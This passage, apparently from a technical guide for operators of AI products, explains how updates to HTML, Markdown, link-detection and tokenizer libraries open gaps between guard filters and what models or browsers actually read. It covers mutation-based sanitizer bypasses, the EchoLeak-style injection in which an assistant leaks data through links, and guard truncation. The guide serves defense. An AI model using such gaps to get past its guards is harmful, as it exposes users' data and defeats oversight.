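Python's version number also may not show whether the parser has changed. Lamb (2026), who maintains Django for the Linux distribution Debian, found that Debian had added the fix to its package of Python 3.13.5 instead of moving to 3.13.6. Django's tests set the expected result based on Python's version number, so they checked for the old result and failed. Lamb replaced the version check with a fixed value. Debian (2026) also had to adapt a Markdown library to the new parser. The operator can find out which behavior a machine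 has by running the invoice fragment through the extractor and checking the output.

In March 2026, Python (2026) extended html.parser's handling of elements whose contents browsers treat as plain text. One such element, `noscript`, holds a message for browsers with JavaScript turned off. Unless a developer sets an option, html.parser still reads that message as a normal part of the page. The shop's assistant may therefore read "Turn on JavaScript to track your parcel" on a page where the customer sees a map.

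Django's `strip_tags()` can supply plain text to a keyword rule, but developers shouldn't treat it as a sanitizer or insert its output directly into a web page. Django's *Security advisory* tells them never to mark that output as safe without first escaping it, which means replacing characters such as angle brackets with codes.

### What libxml2 did and did not adopt

libxml2 is a C library that HTML tools in many programming languages use. GNOME's *libxml2 2.14.0* (2025), the release notes of 27 March, announced that its tokenizer now conforms fully to the modern standard but that it did not yet implement the standard's tree construction. The courier's fragment shows why the second half matters. The browser and html.parser already agreed on the tokens and disagreed about where "Cancelled:" belonged, so a better tokenizer alone would not settle the question.

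The same release can also change how a program writes attributes when it outputs a document. An ä that used to appear as a numeric code may now appear as the letter. A rule that searches the raw output for an accented name could then start matching, and a rule that searches for the numeric code could stop.

This upgrade is harder to install by accident than the Python one. On Linux and similar systems, GNOME changed the version in the library's file name, so a program built for the old library won't load the new one. The operator normally gets it by upgrading the operating system or rebuilding the program. But an ordinary update to a package that includes its own copy of libxml2 could still bring in the change, and a scanner might not list that copy.

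### How cleaning can make markup dangerous

After a sanitizer removes the unsafe parts of a page, it usually writes the rest out as text, which the browser parses again. If the two parsers disagree, text that the sanitizer treated as harmless may become an active element in the browser. Security researchers call this a mutation-based attack because the markup's structure changes between the two parses. Escaping angle brackets in attributes (writing `<` as `&lt;`, for example) prevents some of these attacks because the browser can no longer parse them as the start of a tag.

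Klein and Johns measured how often sanitizers fail in this way. They tested 11 sanitizers written for JavaScript, .NET, PHP, Ruby and Java, using a program they built to generate hard-to-parse HTML. The program started with simple markup that runs a script, then surrounded it with up to 25 layers of other markup, drawing on 47 elements with complicated rules. They passed 12 million different fragments through each sanitizer. If the output still contained the script call, they opened it in the engines behind Chrome, Firefox and Safari to see whether the script ran.

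The researchers got a script past nine of the 11 sanitizers. Six failed with their default settings, and the other three failed only when the researchers allowed more elements. Another 19,843 fragments were harmless until a sanitizer cleaned them. Those are the most troubling result for an operator, because the original page would have been safer to pass to the browser than the cleaned one.

The researchers also scored how closely each sanitizer's tree matched the browser's by measuring the share of text and other leaf nodes that appeared in the same place in both, with 1 meaning identical trees. The two sanitizers they could not bypass, loofah and sanitize-html, scored only 0.22 and 0.39 against Chrome. The most accurate, rgrove/sanitize, scored 0.94 and still failed when it had to allow more elements. A sanitizer can therefore be safe without predicting the browser's tree if it removes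 enough content. Removing that much may suit a comment section, but an AI assistant could lose the part of the message it needs. All 11 sanitizers removed some harmless content because of parsing errors.

Even a perfect implementation of the standard would not match every browser. In the mode that browsers use to parse part of a page, Chrome's engine ran the script in 668,897 of the test fragments, and Firefox ran it in 497,941. Klein and Johns attribute the difference to Firefox departing from the standard. A server-side sanitizer would need information about which browser will parse its output and where on the page the text will go, and none of the sanitizers they tested supported this.

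The effect of upgrading a sanitizer can depend on its settings. The researchers tested an older and a newer version of DOMPurify, a widely used JavaScript sanitizer, each with a different release of the underlying parser. With default settings, the older combination let through 31 fragments and the newer one none. With more elements allowed, the older combination let through 154 and the newer one 341. An operator who allows extra elements therefore can't rely on results for the default settings. The newer combination didn't necessarily have twice as many flaws, because many fragments can exploit the same one.

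These figures are a poor guide to how often sanitizers fail on ordinary pages, because the researchers chose markup that is hard to parse. They used browsers from 2022, and several maintainers have since fixed the flaws. They also counted scripts that ran, but an AI filter may fail without any script running, because it reads a different sentence.

### What an agent sees on the page

Many AI agents open web pages themselves. The guard that screens their input often checks text from an extractor, but the agent may not work from that text.

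| What the agent receives | How it can differ from the extracted text |
|---|---|
| The page's original HTML | Includes comments and attributes, such as picture descriptions |
| The browser's tree, written out as HTML | Includes the browser's repairs and anything that scripts have added |
| The text visible in the browser | Leaves out text that the page's styling hides |
| A screenshot | Includes words inside pictures, but not text further down the page |

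If the courier's page loads the delivery date with a script, an extractor that reads the original HTML misses the date, while an agent using a browser gets it. Upgrading the extractor won't fix this, because it reads the page before the script runs and the agent reads it afterward.

The simplest remedy is to give the agent the extracted text that the guard checked. This works for the shop's assistant, which only needs to find out where a parcel is. It doesn't work for an agent that has to press buttons or fill in forms, but the operator can take the text from that agent's own browser just before each action and send it to the guard. An agent that works from screenshots needs a guard that can read images, since checking the page's text would miss any words in a picture.

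### The browser's built-in sanitizer

The Sanitizer API has the browser both parse and sanitize the HTML, so a separate sanitizer can't interpret it differently. A developer calls `setHTML()` on the element where the text should go. According to MDN's *Element* documentation, the browser parses the text as content for that element, drops elements that aren't valid there, removes unwanted ones and inserts the result.

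A sanitizer library normally returns a cleaned string, which the developer then inserts into the page. Braun, who helped specify the new Sanitizer API, explains in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* that it doesn't return a string because the browser would have to parse it a second time, possibly under different rules, which would allow mutation again. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* lists avoiding this second parse among the API's aims.

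Firefox 148 was the first browser to offer the standardized Sanitizer API, as Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) announced in February. Chrome for Developers (2026) reported its arrival in Chrome 146 on 10 March. web.dev lists support in Edge 146 but not in Safari, so a site with Safari users still needs a library as a fallback. According to Web Platform DX's *Sanitizer API* page, the specification is now part of the HTML Standard. The rules for sanitizing can therefore change continuously, as the rules for parsing do, but the two should stay in step because the browser updates them together.

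The shop could use `setHTML()` to display the assistant's replies to employees, but it would gain little from using the method in its server's filter, because that filter has to send its result as text to a model or someone else's browser. If the shop cleaned the page in a browser on the server, it would still have to write the tree out as a string, and the customer's browser would parse that string again.

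The API is designed to remove content that could run a script, whereas an AI filter mainly needs to catch instructions aimed at the model. An instruction written in plain English contains no script, so `setHTML()` leaves it unchanged and the filter still has to detect it.

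## Checking changes to Markdown and link detection

When the shop's renderer converts the assistant's Markdown to HTML, a pair of brackets or a bare web address can become a link or image, and the employee's browser may then contact a server outside the shop. A link filter therefore has to recognize the same links as the renderer, which is difficult because Markdown has many dialects.

### Why Markdown has dialects

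John Gruber released Markdown in 2004 as a short description of the syntax and a Perl script that converted it to HTML. The description left basic questions open, such as how far to indent a list inside another list, and the script had too many bugs to settle them. Other programmers wrote dozens of versions that answered these questions differently. GitHub points out in its Markdown specification that people often discover these differences late, because nothing in Markdown counts as a syntax error.

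CommonMark, the specification that John MacFarlane edits, replaces the open questions with exact rules and test examples. GitHub had its own dialect by then, and published a formal specification for it based on CommonMark. GitHub (2017) gave as the reason that similar documents could produce "wildly different outputs" in different parsers. GitHub's dialect includes all of CommonMark and adds extensions, among them tables and automatic links. This line shows the effect of the second:

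`Track your parcel at www.example.com/17.`

A parser that follows only CommonMark leaves the whole line as plain text. GitHub's rules turn the address into a link but exclude the full stop.

The developers of a chat product choose a parser and its extensions, so each product can end up with its own Markdown dialect. In PyMarkdown's *Extended Autolinks*, for example, linking bare addresses is off by default. Two products using the same parser version can therefore parse the parcel line differently, so the shop's inventory should list each parser's settings as well as its version.

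### What changed between CommonMark 0.29 and 0.31.2

MacFarlane (2024) published the latest version of *CommonMark Spec*, 0.31.2, in January 2024. GitHub's specification, dated April 2019, is still based on version 0.29 (GitHub, 2019). Debian's *Package* listing for cmark-gfm, GitHub's published parser, also shows only 0.29 releases in current versions of Debian. A company that filters text with a recent CommonMark parser and displays it with GitHub's is therefore parsing it under two different versions of CommonMark.

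Most entries in CommonMark's changelog are typo corrections or added examples. The table lists the entries most likely to matter to a filter, with effects inferred from the rules.

| Version | Change | Possible effect on a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | A link's address may contain spaces if it is in angle brackets | A pattern that allows no spaces misses some links |
| 0.30 | Text inside a `textarea` element stays as typed, even after a blank line | An older parser finds formatting that a newer one doesn't |
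| 0.30 | Form feeds and vertical tabs no longer count as whitespace | Parsers disagree about where some parts of the text end |
| 0.31 | Comments within a line follow the HTML Standard's rule | Text that readers used to see becomes invisible |
| 0.31 | Symbols count as punctuation | Some bold text loses its formatting and shows asterisks |
| 0.31 | `search` always starts a block of raw HTML, and `source` no longer does | Markdown next to these tags may stay as typed |

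The comment rule has the clearest effect on what people read. Suppose an employee's note contains this line:

`Refund sent <!-- ask Ana -- no rush -->`

Until 0.31, a comment within a line could not contain two consecutive hyphens, so an older parser treats everything after "sent" as ordinary text and displays it. A newer parser treats it as a comment, which the browser hides if the renderer passes HTML through. If the filter uses the newer parser and ignores comments, while the display uses the older one, the reader sees words that the filter skipped. If the parsers are swapped, the filter checks words the reader can't see, which at worst causes a false alarm. The line can also be used to quickly test whether two parsers follow the same rule.

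The shop uses two Markdown parsers, markdown-it in the browser and its Python port on the server. chrisjsewell proposed adding the new comment and punctuation rules to the Python port, copying a change markdown-it had already made. Ports normally release such changes later than the original, and in the meantime the filter and the display follow different rules.

### How Markdown parsers inherit Unicode changes

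The change to punctuation matters because a Markdown parser looks at the characters on both sides of an asterisk to decide what it does. If closing asterisks come after punctuation and directly before a letter, they can't end bold text. Consider a reply with a missing space:

`Shipping costs **20€**per parcel.`

Version 0.30 doesn't count the euro sign as punctuation, so "20€" appears in bold. Version 0.31 does, so the asterisks appear in the text instead of making it bold. A rule that searches the displayed text for a price followed by "per parcel" may therefore match only the 0.30 output. The change doesn't add or remove any links, so it is a small problem for most filters.

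But it ties the parser to Unicode's character classes. If the price is in rufiyaa, the same parser makes it bold with Unicode 17.0 tables but shows the asterisks with 18.0 tables, which include the rufiyaa sign.

The tables may come from outside the parser. A code change published on GitHub shows that marked, a JavaScript parser, replaced its own list of extra symbols with the regular-expression engine's classes for punctuation and symbols, so upgrading the JavaScript engine can change marked's output. The C parser cmark has its own tables, and NewReleases' *cmark 0.31.2* lists an update to Unicode 17.0. But Debian (2026) records that its packager had already added Unicode 16.0 data to the previous version, 0.31.1, in March 2025, so two copies of cmark 0.31.1 can have different tables.

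### Why parsers need more attention than the specification

The latest CommonMark revision dates from January 2024, but parsers adopted it at very different times. The PHP League's parser did so in July 2024. The Linux distribution Fedora adopted cmark 0.31 only in January 2026, according to Red Hat's *cmark-0.31.1 is available* (2024). Even cmark, a reference implementation, mistakenly left the `search` change out of its first 0.31 release.

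Parsers also change when the specification doesn't. The PHP League's *Changelog* lists 14 releases between 3 August and 26 November 2026. In one of them, the parser stopped accepting the long s (ſ) as part of an email address. It had accepted the character because a case-insensitive regular expression can match a long s to an ordinary s. In the same release, the parser began treating some tags as HTML instead of displaying them as text. Other releases closed gaps in the parser's filters for raw HTML and unsafe links, and one fixed a bug that an update had introduced eight days earlier.

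An operator can't sensibly skip such releases, because several fix security flaws. Reading only CommonMark's changelog would make link detection seem more stable than it is. The parser's release notes are a better place to look for changes in what counts as a link, though they may describe these changes as ordinary bug fixes.

### How a link can carry data out

AI products filter links because a web address can contain data. Suppose an assistant follows instructions in a hostile email to look up a customer's details and add them to the address of a link in its reply. When an employee clicks the link, the browser sends the whole address, including the details, to the server named in the address. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen attacks of this kind in a dozen products. An image is riskier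 than a link because browsers usually load it without a click.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in which a filter missed some link forms that the renderer accepted. That flaw has been fixed, but a renderer update could create the same kind of mismatch in a filter that used to recognize every accepted form.

### Where a plain-text link ends

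A bare address has no brackets to mark its end. The URL standards give little guidance, because they allow almost any character in some parts of an address, including the full stop that ends the sentence. Programs therefore use different rules to decide where a link ends. Unicode Consortium's *UTS #58* (2026) describes a widely used email program that ends the link halfway through an address containing Greek letters. The new standard, approved in February 2026, is meant to make programs end links in the same place.

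Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Link Detection and Formatting* (2026) leaves the domain name to the existing URL standard and deals with what follows it. Every character has one of five values:

- **Include** characters, such as letters, belong to the link.
- **Hard** characters, such as spaces, end it.
- **Soft** characters, such as full stops, belong to it only if more of the link follows.
- **Open** characters are opening brackets. They belong to the link, and the program remembers them.
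- **Close** characters are closing brackets. They belong to the link only if they match the last remembered opening bracket, and otherwise end it.

Suppose an email contains "(see `www.example.com/returns?order=17`.)". The program reads the address one character at a time and records the last position where the link could safely end. The full stop after the 7 is soft, so that position doesn't change. The program then reaches the closing bracket, whose opening bracket is outside the link, before the address. Because it can't pair the two, it stops and returns the recorded position, just after the 7.

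GitHub's rules give the same result here but differ in other cases:

| Text | GitHub's automatic link | UTS #58 |
|---|---|---|
| `example.com/17` | None, because it lacks "www." or "http" | The whole address |
| `www.example.com/(a))b` | The whole address | Ends after `(a)` |
| `www.example.com/17।` | Includes the danda, the Hindi full stop | Ends after `17` |

GitHub counts brackets only when the address ends with one, and its list of trailing punctuation contains only characters from the English keyboard. This makes the list less suitable for Hindi, but it also means that a new Unicode version won't change where the path ends. However, the JavaScript package *micromark extension gfm autolink literal* ends a domain at any character that Unicode classes as whitespace or punctuation, so a new version could change where the domain ends.

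### How yearly updates move the end of a link

From version 18.0, the Unicode Consortium updates UTS #58 together with the Unicode Standard, as Scherer and Hadley recommended in January. Unassigned code points are hard characters, so they end a link. When Unicode assigns one, it usually becomes an include character, so a link can continue past it.

A page's address might be `www.example.com/under-50R/shoes`, with the rufiyaa sign in place of the R. A program with Unicode 17.0 data ends the link after "50", while one with 18.0 data links the whole address. If the filter has the older data and the display has the newer, the filter approves the shortened address but the employee opens the full one.

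The Unicode Consortium expects such changes to have very little practical effect, because new characters are rare in web addresses and, at worst, a reader has to repair a shortened link. This is a fair assessment for people reading messages, but the risk for a filter depends on what it checks. Both versions of the rufiyaa link lead to the same server, so a rule that approves links by domain treats them the same. A rule that searches the rest of the address for private data could miss any that comes after the rufiyaa sign.

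Unassigned code points can change, and the Consortium also reserves the right to alter the algorithm and the values of existing characters in response to feedback. With each version, it publishes test files that an operator can run against both the filter and the display. The 17.0 file for formatting links contained some errors, corrected in 18.0, so a correct program may fail the older file.

The first switch to UTS #58 will probably change more detected links than any yearly update. Under the standard's suggested approach, developers keep their existing link detector and extend the links it cuts short. After such an update, the detector would recognize a longer part of many Greek or Hindi addresses, while a filter with the old detector would still check only the beginning of each. Adoption is at an early stage. The Ruby library uts58, listed on Ruby Toolbox, finds web links by the new rules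 but leaves out email addresses and doesn't check whether a link is valid.

### Choosing a link defense

The simplest defense searches the model's Markdown for patterns that look like links. The operator needs a pattern for every form of link the renderer's Markdown dialect allows, and has to revise the patterns whenever the parser or its settings change. This defense also blocks harmless text. If a customer asks how to write a link in a product review, the assistant may answer with an example formatted as code. The renderer would display the example as text, but the filter matches it as a link and removes it from the answer.

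A more reliable filter parses the reply, checks each link and image in the resulting tree, removes those it doesn't allow, and renders that same tree. The dialect then matters much less, because any link the parser starts to recognize also appears in the tree the filter checks. This advantage disappears if the display parses the original text again, as the shop's does.

The tree can still lack links written in raw HTML, which Markdown allows and the parser passes along without interpreting. GitHub sanitizes the page after conversion, and the shop could do the same or drop raw HTML altogether. The tree can also lack links that the renderer may add later. According to unified's *mdast util gfm autolink literal*, GitHub looks for automatic links once during parsing and again when it transforms the tree, so a filter should check the tree after the last such step.

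Checking the tree causes some delay for users, because a CommonMark parser can't identify certain links until it has read the whole document. Chat products usually display a reply as the model writes it, so the shop could show the words immediately and make the links clickable at the end.

The third defense limits which servers the browser may contact. A web page can carry a content security policy, a set of rules that controls, among other things, where the browser may load images from. This defense doesn't depend on the Markdown dialect, because the browser checks the request rather than the Markdown that led to it. If a parser update created an unexpected image link, the employee would see a missing picture, but no data would be sent. The policy also blocks legitimate pictures, such as the courier's delivery map, until someone adds their server to it. It gives little protection if it allows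 a server that forwards requests to other addresses.

Limiting images doesn't stop an employee from clicking an ordinary link to another site. For these links, the shop should check the domains in the tree against its own list, or show the full address and ask for confirmation, which adds a click. I would limit images first, since that keeps working after a revision nobody noticed.

The tree and the policy don't help when the shop sends a reply by email, because the customer's email program uses its own rules to detect links. The shop can remove unapproved domains from the text before sending it, including those its own parser doesn't turn into links. To recognize a domain without "www." or "http", the shop needs the official list of endings such as .com, which the Unicode Consortium warns against using without frequent updates. Even a current list will cause false alarms, because "M.Sc."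 and the Python file name `helpers.py` both have the form of a valid domain, so the shop might remove them from a reply.

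## Checking changes to tokenizers

A library upgrade can change where a tokenizer splits an email, even when the shop's earlier steps produce the same text as before. The guard classifier may then give a different verdict. To find the cause, the operator has to compare the tokens from before and after the upgrade, because the text hasn't changed.

### How a tokenizer divides a sentence

A tokenizer works in stages, which Hugging Face lists in order. A normalizer may first lowercase the text or apply a form such as NFKC. A pre-tokenizer then splits the text into rough chunks, often with a regular expression. The pattern for Meta's Llama 3 models takes up to three digits at a time, so it splits "Where is order 17450?" into seven chunks, shown here with vertical bars between them:

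`Where| is| order| |174|50|?`

The pattern for Alibaba's Qwen2 models takes one digit at a time and is otherwise the same, according to a code change in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. The Qwen2 pattern splits the same question into ten chunks.

Next, the tokenizer turns each chunk into tokens from its vocabulary. Byte pair encoding, a widely used method, starts from single characters or bytes and joins pairs that often occurred together in its training text. It never joins pairs across chunks, so a new splitting pattern can change the tokens even if the vocabulary stays the same. Each token has a numeric ID. In one of Hugging Face's small models, "Hello world" becomes 9906 and 1917. A post-processor then adds special tokens, such as start and end markers.

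A decoder turns the model's output tokens back into text and can change that text in the process. A Hugging Face fix for Llama 3 turned off a setting that silently removed the space before full stops and exclamation marks. With that setting on, a part code that the model wrote as "M .40" would reach the shop's output filter as "M.40", and a rule that matches only the original code would miss it.

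### Frozen and live Unicode data

SentencePiece, a tokenization library from Google, keeps its Unicode data in the model file. SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule* explains that the library applies a variant of NFKC by default and stores any custom rule in that file. The library compiles custom rules into a table before storing them, so an operator can upgrade Python or ICU without affecting the table.

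SentencePiece guarantees identical tokens in any environment that uses the same model file, but many operators load these models through other software, which has to reproduce SentencePiece's behavior. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* describes a component that extracts the compiled table from the SentencePiece file. Version 5 of transformers left this table out of some tokenizers. The merging stage can differ too. A developer working on llama.cpp found that Hugging Face's tokenizer for Gemma, a Google model, gave a token for 16 spaces priority over the tokens for longer runs, while SentencePiece did not.

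Other tokenizers depend on data outside the model file. Hugging Face's *Components* lists the Unicode normalization forms NFC, NFD and NFKC as built-in steps, so a tokenizer's file can name a form while the library supplies the tables. A tokenizer written in Python can look characters up in Python's own Unicode tables at runtime. The original tokenizer for Google's BERT model was written in Python, and Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* say that its code remains in `bert_legacy.py` for reference. An operator who still runs Python tokenizer code can search it for `unicodedata`, the module that holds those tables.

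| Step | Location of the Unicode data | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece normalization | Compiled into the model file | A new model file, or software that fails to load the table |
| A standard form named in the tokenizer's file | The tokenizer library | A library upgrade |
| A class such as "any letter" in the splitting pattern | The regular-expression engine | An engine or library upgrade |
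| A lookup through `unicodedata` | Python | A Python upgrade |

The third row is easy to overlook because the pattern is in the model's files, whose hash stays the same when the engine gets new tables. Suppose an email contains a word with a letter added in Unicode 18.0. An engine with older tables treats the letter as a symbol and may split the word there, while an engine with newer tables keeps the word in one chunk.

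Newer Unicode tables aren't necessarily better for the guard, because it was trained with the tables that were current when its developer trained it. The effect is probably tiny for most shops, because few customers use letters added to Unicode only months ago.

### Why a guard needs the tokens it was trained on

A guard classifier learns a list of numbers for each token ID and which sequences of IDs tend to go with which label. If an upgrade splits a word differently, the guard receives a combination of IDs that may have been rare in its training data, even though the word's meaning hasn't changed. If the tokenizer uses an entirely different vocabulary from the one the guard was trained with, the IDs stand for unrelated pieces of text. This may have happened in Baharababah's test of Llama Guard, where the choice of tokenizer changed every verdict from "unsafe" to "safe".

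The guard and the main model can use different tokenizers. Their vocabularies often differ because different teams trained the models, and each works properly as long as it uses the tokenizer it was trained with. When the vocabularies differ, giving both models the same tokenizer would break at least one of them.

A difference in normalization is more serious because the two models receive different characters. According to Hugging Face, the Llama tokenizer in version 5 of transformers doesn't normalize its input, whereas SentencePiece does so by default. Suppose a customer orders "10² tiles" from a shop whose guard model uses SentencePiece and whose main model uses the Llama tokenizer. The guard classifies an order for 102 tiles, while the main model may correctly read it as 100. Applying NFKC once for both models would remove the mismatch but give both the wrong number.

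### The llama.cpp fixes for Llama 3

Many people run Llama 3 through llama.cpp, which needs the model in its own file format, GGUF. In April 2024, *llama : improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support* (ggerganov, 2024) reworked how llama.cpp splits text before merging. The change, recorded in llama.cpp's *llama : fix BPE pre-tokenization*, added separate splitting patterns for Llama 3 and other models, and a label in each GGUF file to identify the pattern the model needs. For older files, which had no label, llama.cpp used a default pattern and printed a warning in capitals that output quality would be degraded.

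In *kv_override issue with string values*, a discussion begun by Erhan1706 (2024), another user reported this warning with a compressed copy of the guard model Llama Guard 2. Nobody in the discussion measured whether the guard's verdicts had changed. Erhan1706 had tried to repair an ordinary Llama 3 file by supplying the missing label from Python, but a bug in the Python package passed on an empty value, so the program kept the default pattern. Erhan1706 found the bug because the log showed the empty value. An operator who applied the same repair and didn't read the log would have thought the problem was solved.

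The new Llama 3 pattern still had a fault. Sneakr reported in *Llama3 GGUF conversion with merged LORA Adapter seems to lose training data* that a fine-tuned Llama 3 gave the expected answers in Python but not after conversion to GGUF. When asked who made it, the converted model answered "Meta", as the original Llama would, but it kept the humor and style of speech from the fine-tuning. The model still worked in Python when compressed to four bits, so compression wasn't the cause.

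Other users traced at least part of the problem to the splitting pattern. In a comment quoted in *You think you could re-quant with the regex fix?*, one user reported that replacing the pattern in llama.cpp's code restored the "fingerprint" used as a test, but had tested nothing else. A later fix changed how llama.cpp runs the model and left the model file unchanged.

Sneakr's report may also apply to guards, since they are often fine-tuned models too. If different tokens can erase one trained behavior and leave another, a guard could conceivably keep catching one kind of harmful message while missing another. A quick check with a few obvious examples might then miss the problem. This is an inference from a chatbot's behavior, and nobody has published the equivalent test on a guard.

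Wrong answers are weaker evidence of a tokenizer fault than they look, because the prompt format can also cause them. In *Anyone experiences quality degrade for math question?*, a Llama 3 file answered that 3333 + 777 was 11110, and users suspected the way the program split digits. Later, the user who reported the error got the right answer, 4110, from an older file that still triggered a warning, by formatting the prompt with the model's proper chat template. The user then doubted that the fix to digit splitting was needed.

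Token counts are easier to interpret. On 11 May, llama.cpp (2024) fixed a case in which it split one Vietnamese word into three tokens, while Hugging Face's software produced one. Another llama.cpp change, *Tokenizer SPM fixes for phi-3 and llama-spm*, made the project's automated server tests fail, apparently because the corrected tokens changed the text that the models generated.

To get the fix for how llama.cpp splits HTML tags and runs of spaces for Gemma, people had to convert their model files again as well as upgrade the program. raphaelbgr's *fix*, a proposed change to Microsoft's BitNet software, addresses a fault in the converter, which never writes the label and so causes degraded or incoherent output. An operator who runs a converted guard should therefore record the converter's version as well as llama.cpp's. llama.cpp also continues to change for new models, and a more recent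 release added special handling of line breaks for Gemma 4.

### A wrong pattern for Mistral's models

Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* reports that Hugging Face's copy of the tokenizer for Mistral Small 3.1 had the wrong splitting pattern. For example, when the word "The" appears in single quotation marks, Mistral AI's own software splits off each quotation mark and keeps the word whole, but Hugging Face's version split the word into "T" and "he".

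The cause was a rule for English contractions. The wrong pattern matches an apostrophe followed by an upper or lower case t, as in "don't". It therefore treats the opening quotation mark and the T as the end of a contraction and starts a new chunk at "he". The tokenizer can't join pieces from different chunks, so it never forms the token "The".

Mistral AI noticed a discrepancy in less than 1% of tokens, but it isn't spread evenly. A customer who puts capitalized product names in single quotation marks could trigger it several times in one email, while another customer might never trigger it.

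Hugging Face's *Releases* records a tokenizer fix in version 4.57.2 on 24 November 2025. The next day, the company released 4.57.3 to correct a bug that affected models loaded from local files. It apologized that its automated tests had missed the bug and said it would withdraw 4.57.2. An operator who installed the tokenizer fix immediately might have had to upgrade twice in two days.

Installing the fix could be the wrong choice for a fine-tuned guard. Mistral AI warned that anyone who had used Hugging Face's tokenizer to train from this model had loaded a "broken" one, and expected further training to reduce the effect over time. A guard trained this way has at least partly adapted to the wrong tokens. Correcting the pattern afterwards would make its input less like what it was trained on, so the operator should keep the old pattern until a test shows that the guard does at least as well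 with the new one.

The fix also came with a misleading warning that users should set an option named `fix_mistral_regex`. A user in Mistral AI's discussion complained of seeing it "a few thousand times" while loading a Llama 3 tokenizer unrelated to Mistral. The pattern that was wrong for Mistral appears to be correct for Llama 3, so following the warning might have broken a working tokenizer.

Some software decides for the operator whether to apply the Mistral correction. *Toke(n)icer*, a Python package that repairs known tokenizer faults, applies it to affected models by default. Version 0.0.18 changed how the package uses a model's configuration to make that decision. Operators who use such a package have another dependency to track, and should check whether the option is on instead of inferring it from the version of transformers.

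### What Transformers 5 changed

Before version 5, the transformers library had two tokenizers for many models, a "slow" one in Python and a "fast" one in Rust. They were supposed to give identical results, but Hugging Face acknowledges that differences between them caused subtle bugs. In a Mistral Nemo example from the thread *use_fast=False tokenizer broken*, the slow tokenizer split four words joined by full stops into 11 tokens because it had an old pattern, while the fast one split them into four.

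Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* announced that the company would drop the distinction between slow and fast tokenizers and concentrate on the Rust software. Version 5 has one tokenizer file per model. This should reduce version skew in the long run, but if a guard's developer trained it with a slow tokenizer, the upgrade may replace that tokenizer with one that splits some text differently.

The library still chooses among several backends, the programs that split the text, depending on which files and packages it finds. Hugging Face calls this choice transparent in its release notes, meaning developers can load a tokenizer with the same command as before. But two servers with the same version of transformers could conceivably use different backends if one lacks a package. An operator can check by printing the tokenizer's class on each server.

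Version 5 also removed a workaround for T5's maximum input length, so T5 tokenizers now follow the same rules as others. A guard built on T5 could start cutting long emails at a different point, depending on the length set in its files. Hugging Face published no measurements of the change's effect.

The same upgrade can change a guard's scores even if every token stays the same. Earlier versions loaded models in 32-bit precision by default, while version 5 uses the precision the developer saved them in, which is often 16-bit. An operator who sees different scores after upgrading should compare the tokens first. If they match, setting the precision back to 32 bits would be a sensible next step.

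Version 5 makes tokenizers easier to check. In version 4, developers often had to search through saved files to find out how a tokenizer normalized text. In version 5, this is in the code for each type of tokenizer, and developers can print the normalizer and the splitting pattern directly.

### Larger vocabularies in newer models

Recent models tend to have larger vocabularies. The Llama 3 file that Erhan1706 loaded in 2024 had 128,256 entries, and the official tokenizer for Mistral Small 3.1 defaults to 131,072. *Chapter 2 · Tokenization*, an online tutorial, puts the vocabulary of Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5 at about 248,320.

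A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens, because more words and word parts have their own entry, but the reduction depends on the text. If most of the new entries are for Chinese or computer code, an English email may need nearly as many tokens as before. Vocabulary size is therefore a poor basis for a new length limit, and the shop should instead count the tokens in a sample of its own emails with both tokenizers.

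Qwen3.5's tokenizer can represent any character because its vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes. The rufiyaa sign takes three bytes in UTF-8, so a tokenizer like this can write it as three tokens even if the sign wasn't in its training data. Some older tokenizers instead replace anything they can't represent with a single "unknown" token. A guard that uses one of these can't distinguish the rufiyaa sign from any other character missing from its vocabulary.

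### When a guard can read only 512 tokens

Small classifiers often have a limit of 512 tokens, which covers 2,048 characters at four characters per token but only 1,536 at three. The start and end markers usually count towards the limit too, so the text that fits is a few characters shorter.

| | Four characters per token | Three characters per token |
|---|---|---|
| Text that fits in 512 tokens | 2,048 characters | 1,536 characters |
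| Email of 2,000 characters, truncated | Guard reads all of it | Guard misses the last 464 characters |
| Email of 8,000 characters, in chunks | 4 chunks | 6 chunks |

The number of characters per token can fall when the operator replaces the guard with a new version, when a library changes the splitting pattern, or when customers write in another language. Maldivian text in Thaana takes two bytes per letter in UTF-8. If a byte-based tokenizer had learned no merges for it, every letter would need two tokens, and 512 tokens would cover 256 letters.

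In Hugging Face's library, a developer can turn on truncation with one option, and the tokenizer then discards any text that exceeds the model's maximum length. The guard labels the part it received as usual, and the label doesn't show that the rest was missing. If the main model receives the whole email, it processes text that the guard never checked.

Chunking avoids this by dividing the email into pieces and checking each one. It takes more computing time, and it raises the number of false alarms if the shop holds an email whenever any chunk scores above the threshold. Suppose the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent. A harmless email then has a 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, chance of being held if it is split into four chunks, and about 5.9% if it is split into six. Chunks of one email resemble each other, so the true figures are probably lower, but a tokenizer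 change that splits the same email into more chunks could still cause more false alarms even if the threshold stays the same.

A sentence may also be split between two chunks, so that the guard checks only part of it at a time. Developers often overlap neighboring chunks to prevent this. If a tokenizer change reduces the average from four characters per token to three, a 64-token overlap shrinks from 256 characters to 192, and a long sentence that used to fit inside it may no longer fit.

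The worst arrangement is to split input into chunks and then truncate each chunk by accident. Suppose the shop cuts emails into chunks of 512 tokens using the main model's tokenizer, which averages four characters per token, while the guard's tokenizer averages three. Each full chunk has 2,048 characters, or about 683 of the guard's tokens. If the guard truncates at 512, it misses the last quarter of every full chunk, while the operator believes the guard checks the whole email. The shop should measure chunks with the guard's tokenizer and log any input that still exceeds the limit.

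Library upgrades can affect chunking too. Some programs build the next chunk from the tokens left over after truncation. Hugging Face's *Migrating from previous packages* warned users moving to version 4 that the Python and Rust tokenizers handle these tokens differently. Any chunking code that still expects the Python behavior needs rechecking before the move to version 5.

### Comparing tokens before and after an upgrade

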